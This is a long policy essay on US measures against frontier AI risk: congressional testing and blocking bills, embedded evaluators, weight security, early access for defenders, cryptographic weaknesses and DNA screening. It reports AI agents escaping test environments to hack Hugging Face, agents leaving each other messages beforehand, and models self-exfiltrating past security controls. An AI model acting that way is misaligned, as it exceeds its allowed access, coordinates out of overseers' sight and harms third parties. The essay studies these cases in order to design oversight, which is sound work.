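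Treating separate defences as independent can also be misleading. If safeguards, monitoring and network security each independently fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But one company runs all three, and a single decision to cut corners could weaken them at the same time. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory argue more broadly, in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, that the planned US defence programme, designed before AI was this capable, cannot by itself preserve national security against threats that use AI.

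Critics who argue that an uncovered threat makes the two tools inadequate must therefore show that the threat is serious, that other defences leave much of it in place, and that some further measure would reduce it without unacceptable drawbacks. Their case is strongest for AI-driven research inside companies, because software patches and intelligence work aimed abroad do little about it, and no federal law requires a company to show outsiders what its internal models can do. However, nobody has shown that such research will speed up enough to cause a catastrophe. The evidence is much better for escaping agents, but ordinary security might remove more of the danger.

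### Why the next emergency may be harder

The government improvised in June, and no catastrophe followed. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), an article for the national-security site Lawfare, explains why improvising may work less well next time.

Mythos was an easy case in some ways. Makers of important software, such as Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a private version to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. A head start of a few weeks might have been enough. Officials could also suspend the model and later restore it.

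An improvised response works if defenders can finish their preparations before the dangerous ability spreads. A well-run software company can repair many flaws in the few months before open-weight models catch up. Preparing for a new pathogen takes much longer, because it may require new vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and sturdier infrastructure. If officials begin only when a test reveals a dangerous biological ability, an open-weight model with the same ability may be released before they finish.

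Publishing weights and exporting chips are also hard to undo. Leicht and Phillips-Robins give the example of a chip shortage that forces the US government to choose between supplying its armed forces, its allies and private companies. By then, the decisions that caused the shortage would be months or years old and the chips would be abroad. Critics reply that electricity now limits data centres more than chips do, in which case the country loses less by selling them.

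Cyber risks can be harder to deal with because repairs have to reach schools, hospitals and small government offices that may have no security staff. In October, Casper expected an open-weight model to match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas.

Officials who have no prepared response may also improvise badly, either doing nothing or banning a model outright. After the June shutdown, Rasser (2026) called for an option between the two in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry that a developer that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model might not tell a government that could shut it down, leaving officials less time to prepare.

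### The case for treating AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the premises behind predictions of AI catastrophe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero.

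"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might steal them, and its owners would shut it down at once. The paper argues that people will trust a system with important jobs only after it has behaved well in minor ones, so dangerous systems would fail long before they could do catastrophic harm.

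On misuse, they argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email could be used for marketing or for phishing, which tricks people into revealing passwords. They would therefore rely mainly on email filters, secure software and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, because they say it would concentrate the technology in a few companies and fail suddenly if somebody leaked a model's weights. They prefer policies that build resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

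The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* agrees with the critics that the present tools are not enough, though it disagrees with many of them about whether to add more restrictions. It accepts that voluntary pre-release tests could give defenders time and describes chip controls as a modest intervention. But it argues that limiting access gains a few months at most, and it calls for heavy investment in resilience.

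Events in 2026 weakened one part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, before anyone had trusted them with anything, rather than after working their way up through minor jobs. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now call for urgent policy to prevent such incidents and want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

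They still think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. That is a fair reading of events so far, but as the essay *AI is not normal technology* argues, gradual effects at the start don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

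Surveys of experts can't settle the disagreement. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced a survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the specialists judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk had more than a 10% chance of turning catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such numbers are personal judgements, since there are no similar past events to count. The study also counted any loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, a much lower bar than human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation.

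Governments have not built enough resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this and blame a federal government that struggles with ordinary policymaking. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that perfect resilience to pathogens is nearly impossible. Until better defences exist, delaying access to a dangerous model by even a few months has some value.

### Would binding limits cost America its lead?

The Trump administration opposes binding rules on AI. The best argument for this position is that the American lead is small. If Chinese models are about half a year behind, a rule that slowed American companies by half a year would erase that lead. The most capable systems might then come from a government that American voters and courts cannot restrain. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that even supporters of regulation worry that licensing would damage the industry as it competes with China.

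The administration's objection is strongest against rules that limit training itself. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) distinguishes slowing the development of AI from slowing its release. A company that waits 30 days to release a model can keep training the next one, so its technical lead hardly changes, though it loses a month of sales that would help pay for more chips. A rule requiring stronger protection of model weights could even preserve the lead, since a successful theft would quickly erase much of it.

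The administration has also delayed American models without publishing a standard, so companies already face intervention they can't plan for. Waiting for a disaster could make matters worse. Breaking Defense (2026) warned that a major terrorist attack involving AI could lead to unpredictable, heavy-handed rules that hold back American companies and benefit China.

Some people also doubt that the lead is worth much expense. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the decision to allow H200 sales. It argued that strict chip controls make sense only if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is close, and that progress had plateaued. The results on Britain's hardest cyber range do not fit a plateau, and a model needn't be superintelligent to help with a serious attack.

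### Would better versions of the same tools be enough?

On a more moderate view, the two tools have failed in places because of poor funding and weak management, both at CAISI and in the enforcement of chip controls. Observer compares AI companies to drug laboratories, which can experiment freely as long as somebody tests each product thoroughly before the public gets it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also think voluntary reviews by CAISI are the right place to start.

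More money would help with some threats. CAISI could prepare tests for open-weight models on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards, and a larger staff could test groups of agents together, which might give some warning of harmful interactions. More officers abroad would catch more smuggled chips.

If both tools worked perfectly, so that testers caught every dangerous ability and no chips were smuggled, well-guarded hosted models would be safer and China would fall further behind. But an American company could still keep its best model internal and use it for research, and its executives could still give it any order they liked. An agent could still escape during training, and a state could still steal a model's weights and run them on chips it already had.

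Rosen and Covino propose extending the tests to training and internal use. This would address several of these gaps, but companies could refuse unless a law compelled them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins support CAISI's reviews but say that a focus on deployment misses some of the most serious future risks, because those may come from models that companies use only internally.

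## Would mandatory testing with power to block a model close the gap?

Mandatory testing would close much of the gap inside the United States if it covered training and internal use as well as release, and if somebody could act on a bad result. Three proposals in Congress in early December 2026 would require outside scrutiny and let the government block a dangerous model. Of these, only the SAFE AI Act clearly requires tests before a company uses a model internally, and most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law.

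### Three bills in Congress

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a plan by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The plan would have required developers to submit systems above a compute threshold to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market.

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

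*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. For FRONTIER, the table also uses WLRN's description of the July version in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
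| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations, which the regulator licenses |
| When | Before internal or external deployment | Before release | Through audits and continuing assessments |
| Does internal use count? | Yes | Approval is tied to release | The July version allows officials to suspend development |
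| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | The regulator, by withholding approval | The commerce secretary, in the July version |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Approval required for each advanced model | No |

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" when she announced the plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), so the sponsors evidently had cases like Hugging Face in mind. She also promised civil penalties for violations. FRONTIER's July version allowed civil or criminal penalties against a company that defied a suspension. Hashim and colleagues give no liability rules or start dates for MONITOR and FRONTIER.

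SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.2 to 4.7 months, as METR's software results and UK AISI's cyber results implied early this year, it would grow 14- to 20-fold in that time. A new regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, but until it has done so, the secretary could stop a model but would have no evaluators to advise him on when to do it.

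The bills also have to pass, and any left unfinished when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, but have no settled plan for AI. Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

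### When could the government say no?

MONITOR would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Under a blocking power, a model can be released unless officials find a reason to stop it. The choice matters because tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can prove that it lacks one. An inconclusive test can keep a model off the market under licensing, but lets it through under a blocking power. Licensing therefore leads to more needless delays, and blocking to more dangerous releases. SAFE falls between the two, since models would have to meet government standards and the secretary could also block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

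The threshold for blocking a model matters as much as who applies it. FRONTIER's July version let the secretary act against an "imminent catastrophic risk". A capability evaluation can show that a model could help with an attack, but rarely that one is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for officials to have the power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

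Under Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. He has a point, since in June the department took Fable 5 offline with a letter and about 90 minutes' notice. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty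 reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

A bill's definitions can also leave out the case that prompted it. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began during an evaluation of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the act might not have applied to it.

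### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive asked Congress for more than his company's October draft had offered. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He proposes five principles for legislation:

1. Companies should assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
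2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, should test models. The government should be able to block release, training or internal use.
3. Evaluators with "employee-like access" should work inside the companies.
4. A company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. A company whose models pass certain capability levels should not go further until its safeguards have improved to match.

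The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. They would also include attempts to get past the security protecting model weights and secret methods, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). These attempts would help against theft by a foreign state, a risk that ordinary capability evaluations do not measure. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process to block a model.

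Anthropic has adopted some of this voluntarily. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, the company now assesses the risks of training and using models internally. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 more due to follow. Before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, it plans to try waiting 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

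*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics think they are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi notes that Amodei offers the principles as a minimum, but Zvi thinks even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate.

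### Limiting the pace of development

SAFE is the first of these bills to directly address how fast AI improves. It would let CAISI require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require them to maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the bill could in effect ban fully automated AI research, the threat that present tools do least to address.

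A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce because officials can check it before training starts. For example, CAISI might let a company increase the compute in its largest training run by only 50% a year. But if better methods tripled training efficiency that year, the new model would have the equivalent of 4.5 times as much compute, so the limit would slow progress by less than it appeared to.

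A limit on capabilities addresses the danger more directly but requires a reliable way to measure them. METR's software tasks are already too easy for the best models, and abilities can jump from one model to the next, as they did on UK AISI's hardest cyber range. A company might not know that a model exceeded the limit until training had finished, in which case CAISI would have to restrict how the company used it.

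Zvi reports that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time as another way to track progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. This measure avoids the need for ever harder tasks. But base models have been through pre-training only, so it would miss improvements from later training, including the reinforcement learning that makes agents better at hacking.

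Amodei's waiting period needs no measure of this kind, although somebody must still decide which models count as powerful. Suppose a company's existing model doubles the speed of its research and a new one would triple it. During a 90-day wait, the company would do research that would take 180 days without AI, rather than the 270 days' worth it could do with the new model. It could then use the new model to make up the difference in 30 days, so the rule would delay it by about a month. The 14-day version would delay it by less than five days. In return, evaluators would have time to study the new model before it helped build the next one.

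A weaker proposal would only collect information. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* describes a bill that would let CAISI ask developers how much research their systems complete without human review. Participation in the evaluations would remain voluntary, so the company automating its research fastest could withhold figures that CAISI would need to set a sensible limit.

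### Evaluators inside the companies

Tests before internal deployment would still come too late for dangers that arise during training, such as the messages that OpenAI's agents left each other before the Hugging Face attack. An embedded evaluator might notice such behaviour as it develops.

To close the gap, the evaluator would need access to unfinished models, including versions without safeguards, and to the transcripts of training and evaluation runs. It would also need to see alerts from the company's monitoring software and be free to question the staff who handled them. An ordinary account on the finished model would provide none of this. The fuller access might also help against executives who tried to misuse an obedient model, because an outsider might spot unusual instructions or a secret training run. Government evaluators would be a poor defence if the government itself were misusing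 the model.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to taking in evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. InfoCom reports that Anthropic already works with evaluators who have inside access. According to Zvi, OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluation. Schiff praised the idea in September, and *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for "truly independent monitors" and a law requiring them at every company. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can end access when the findings become inconvenient.

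Independence depends largely on who chooses and pays the evaluators. Anthropic's October draft would have let companies pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Under that rule, a company couldn't pay for a favorable result, but it could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. A regulator could prevent this by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the evaluators itself. The evaluators would also need a right to report to officials without the company's permission. The October draft partly provided for this by requiring them to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

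Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, objects that many AI safety groups have financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so Anthropic's proposals would put its friends in charge of its competitors. The article assumes the worst about people's motives, but the field is small enough that conflicts of interest are likely. Evaluators could disclose their ties and decline to evaluate companies in which they have a stake. SAFE would instead use government employees, who would not depend on a developer for their pay, though some might hope to work for one later.

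When staff notice a problem, as OpenAI's own did, somebody with authority still has to stop the run. SAFE would let evaluators take their findings to a commerce secretary with emergency powers, a substantial advantage over the voluntary arrangements.

### State laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to be open about how they manage severe risks. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside audit of whether a company follows its own safety policies. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, which suggests that they don't expect it to be much of a burden.

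An audit of this kind can catch a company that breaks its promises, but a company with weak policies could pass easily. California lawmakers have also turned to mandatory audits this year, and CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) found in October that they were still learning about the pitfalls.

People who otherwise agree are divided over whether federal law should replace these rules. FRONTIER grew out of a June draft that would have overridden many state laws for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a September Senate draft also combined a power to block models with the removal of state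 laws. The three December proposals would instead set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Amodei now opposes broad preemption too, although Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws.

### Are there enough competent testers?

A law can require a test that nobody knows how to do well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this objection to OpenAI's published plan for federal rules, arguing that the plan's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. Developers can also pay specialists far more than a small federal office can.

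Supporters of private verifiers see this objection as a reason to license them. The Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that much of the best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which rely on whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing would give such groups a legal role and attract money and talent to the field. Fathom adds that competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than Congress could rewrite a statute.

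Licensing verifiers could increase the number of testers, but verifiers could also compete for business by offering easy passes. As a safeguard, Fathom proposes that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that did poor work. This would work reasonably well for common failures such as break-ins by AI agents, which would quickly reveal a careless verifier. It would be of little use against a rare catastrophe, because officials would learn of the verifier's mistake only afterwards. The regulator could check verifiers in advance by giving them models with known dangerous abilities and seeing which verifiers detected those abilities.

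### Who sets the standard, and who decides?

A blocking power would give whoever controls the Commerce Department considerable influence over some of the country's most valuable companies. The contest among presidential advisers over Fable and Mythos in June shows why this is worrying. Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. Licensing may increase the temptation to abuse this power, since a company would need approval for every advanced model.

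Published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would make it harder to punish a company for political reasons. Anthropic's October proposal to require a judge's order offers stronger protection, but a judge may be too slow when a model is already causing harm. Congress could let the secretary stop a model at once, provided a judge confirms the order within days.

Courts are less useful against favouritism, because a company will appeal against a refusal but nobody is likely to appeal when officials approve a friendly company's dangerous model. The best protection against this is to publish the evaluators' main findings, without sensitive details, so that outsiders can see when the secretary has overruled the evaluators.

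Under SAFE, the government would write the safety standards, test the models and decide whether to block them. Mingyan Liu of the Federation of American Scientists found the same flaw in the June executive order. MONITOR and FRONTIER give the testing to private organisations, but those may depend on developers for income.

Liu proposed having federally funded research centres check the official assessments. Such a centre could repeat a sample of the tests without relying on a developer's money or taking orders from the officials whose work it was checking. It would still depend on government funding and compete for the same scarce specialists. Repeating tests only for the closest decisions would keep the cost down.

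### Large, small and foreign developers

Compliance costs are harder for a small company to absorb than for OpenAI, so a testing law could protect leading developers from competition. FRONTIER's sponsors tried to avoid this by varying the bill's requirements with a developer's size. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, said it would apply only to the handful of companies developing the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

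Exempting smaller companies creates a different risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a commercial system only if training it cost over $100 million and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new company with a dangerous model and few customers would be exempt. A threshold based on capability or training compute would identify dangerous models more reliably than one based on revenue.

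Broader licensing plans would do more to entrench the leading AI companies. Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, every AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, renewed every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Smaller companies would need a charter from a new authority.

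None of these proposals would give American evaluators access to laboratories in China. Amodei therefore wants to combine domestic rules with tighter export controls that would end shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and block remote access to chips from there. Trump has argued that the regulation AI leaders ask for would drive their own companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

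Mandatory American testing would not bind foreign developers, but that only partly weakens the case for it. American companies still build the most capable models, so the rules would cover many dangerous abilities when they first appeared. They would also cover the agents and automated research inside those companies, which pose an immediate danger whether or not the rules bind foreign developers. They would not cover a similar Chinese model that appeared a few months later.

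Schiff sees competition as another reason to make the rules binding. He argues in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that a company that puts safety first risks falling behind, which makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain. A federal law would relieve that pressure among American companies, but competition with China would remain.

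## What would limit the damage once a dangerous capability exists?

Testing can reveal a dangerous capability and export controls can delay the next developer, but neither keeps the capability scarce for long. Rosen and Covino noted that while the White House was still weighing its response to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly already shown similar cyber abilities. Open-weight models catch up some months later. Other measures are therefore meant to make models harder to steal, fix vulnerable systems before an attack, or contain the harm afterwards.

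### Protecting the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five security levels according to which attackers a company's defences should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
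| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The Financial Times reported on 4 December that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below. It cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither is "even fully" at level 3, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its defences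 would not stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers, and said no leading developer had reached the level needed. Nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen either company's weights.

Better protection mostly means making the weights harder to reach and move. Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive material. A company can also cap how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights, as Anthropic began to do in 2025. Copying weights the size of Kimi K3's, 2.8 terabytes, would take about 37 minutes at 10 gigabits per second but 26 days at 10 megabits per second, which would give the security team time to notice the copying.

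These precautions slow research, because staff need to move models around and run experiments on them. A company that takes them bears all of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to the country. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, therefore thinks the companies should "be required to do a lot more". Rosen and Covino want the government to help by developing standards for high-security data centres and paying for research on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it. They also want the NSA to look for intruders alongside any developer that agrees.

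Strong security for model weights reduces the threat of theft by a state. It also helps with one form of loss of control, since a model that tried to copy itself to outside computers would face the same barriers as a human thief. It would not stop an agent from doing damage with access that its developer had given it, and it is irrelevant to open-weight models and to a rival's own systems. A cap on data transfer also does not protect research secrets, because a description of a new training method is small enough to email.

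### A head start for defenders

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access.

Mythos Preview soon found more software flaws than people could repair. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla said a single version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. But Anthropic said at the announcement that over 99% of the flaws it had found had no patch yet, so it could not safely describe them in public.

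Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, so the partners' head start was shorter than that. Their lead over open-weight models, which trail by four to six months, was long enough to write most patches but left only one to three months to install them.

Installation is often the slower part. A browser updates itself within days, while a hospital may have to test a patch against old medical equipment first. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and target anyone who has not updated. A capable model makes that comparison faster. Early access therefore protects the customers of large software companies much better than it protects a small water utility.

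In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter about this problem. According to Axios's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), organisations had only months to prepare. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the letter asked organisations to fix weaknesses in their own software and governments to coordinate communication with industry. The letter did not commit anyone to paying for the work. Rosen and Covino propose more concrete steps. They suggest that the NSA and CISA use AI to attack federal networks to find their weaknesses, and that the Energy Department's laboratories help operators of power and water systems do the same. They add that limiting access to a model helps defenders only if agencies also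 pass threat information on quickly.

Defender access works best against cyberattacks that exploit flaws in widely used software, whether the attacker is a person or an escaped AI agent. But in 2026 Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems partly through weak passwords, which software makers can't patch, and an agent that already has valid credentials doesn't need to exploit a flaw.

### Weaknesses in encryption

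Some weaknesses take years to repair. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, which had mentioned them publicly on 2 December.

Much of the internet depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open network and lets a computer check who signed a piece of software. Its security relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve the problems behind the most common methods. NIST has therefore issued post-quantum standards based on different mathematical problems.

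News reports often conflated two separate disclosures. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the grids of points behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The main result was a quantum attack that would beat earlier methods only on keys far larger than anyone uses. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* cites 21 independent cryptographers who said that, at real key sizes, the attack is much slower than existing ones, which are themselves impractical. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that both standards use, though it still considers the standards among the strongest methods available.

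The weaknesses announced on 5 December are unrelated to those papers. OpenAI and Anthropic said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, do not affect the post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and the American agencies have not named the affected systems (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026). The public statements also do not give the resources an attack would require or establish that anyone has carried one out. Free Press Journal therefore went further than the companies or the agencies when it claimed that the companies had "developed software capable of breaking certain encryption standards".

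Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC said the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a separate statement on the same day, it and two other agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). Both statements can be true if an attack is difficult today but likely to become easier before organisations replace their encryption.

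The government wants encryption systems upgraded faster. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle, backed that call, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. A June White House memo requires federal agencies to protect key exchange on their most important systems by the end of 2030 and digital signatures by the end of 2031, with most other systems to follow by 2035. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish their own upgrades in the first half of 2027.

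The hurry makes sense because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the condition for trouble in a simple formula. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years until migration is complete and *z* the years until an attack works. Some data will be exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 4 years, and a practical attack arrives in 12. Anything a hospital sends in the last two years before it finishes migrating will still be sensitive when an attacker can read it. Finishing in two years would prevent this, but no migration protects messages an adversary has already stored.

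Much of the work is finding out where an organisation uses cryptography. The NSA told operators of national security systems to make an inventory and start with firmware, the basic software built into a device, because they may not be able to change how a device checks firmware after buying it. Some hardware will have to be retired, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The independent cryptographers also recommend hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both (Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*). The lattice papers strengthen the case for hybrids, because AI may one day find a serious weakness in the new standards too.

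There is disagreement about whether OpenAI and Anthropic should continue their research into cryptographic weaknesses. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend it. The Financial Times described a narrower request, to confine the work to small teams that coordinate with the agency. The companies answered that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That is a good reason to continue, but any findings could be stolen, and the two companies' security is reportedly too weak to keep out a determined state. Confining the work to small teams would reduce that risk and disrupt the research less than a full suspension.

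Migration protects against spies and criminals who could otherwise read private data or forge signatures, and it would deny an out-of-control agent the same methods. It does not protect against stolen passwords or badly written software, which attackers exploit far more often than they attack the underlying mathematics.

### Preparing for a pathogen

Someone who has learned from a model how to make a virus still needs the physical material, and one way to get it is to order synthetic DNA. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA before shipping the order.

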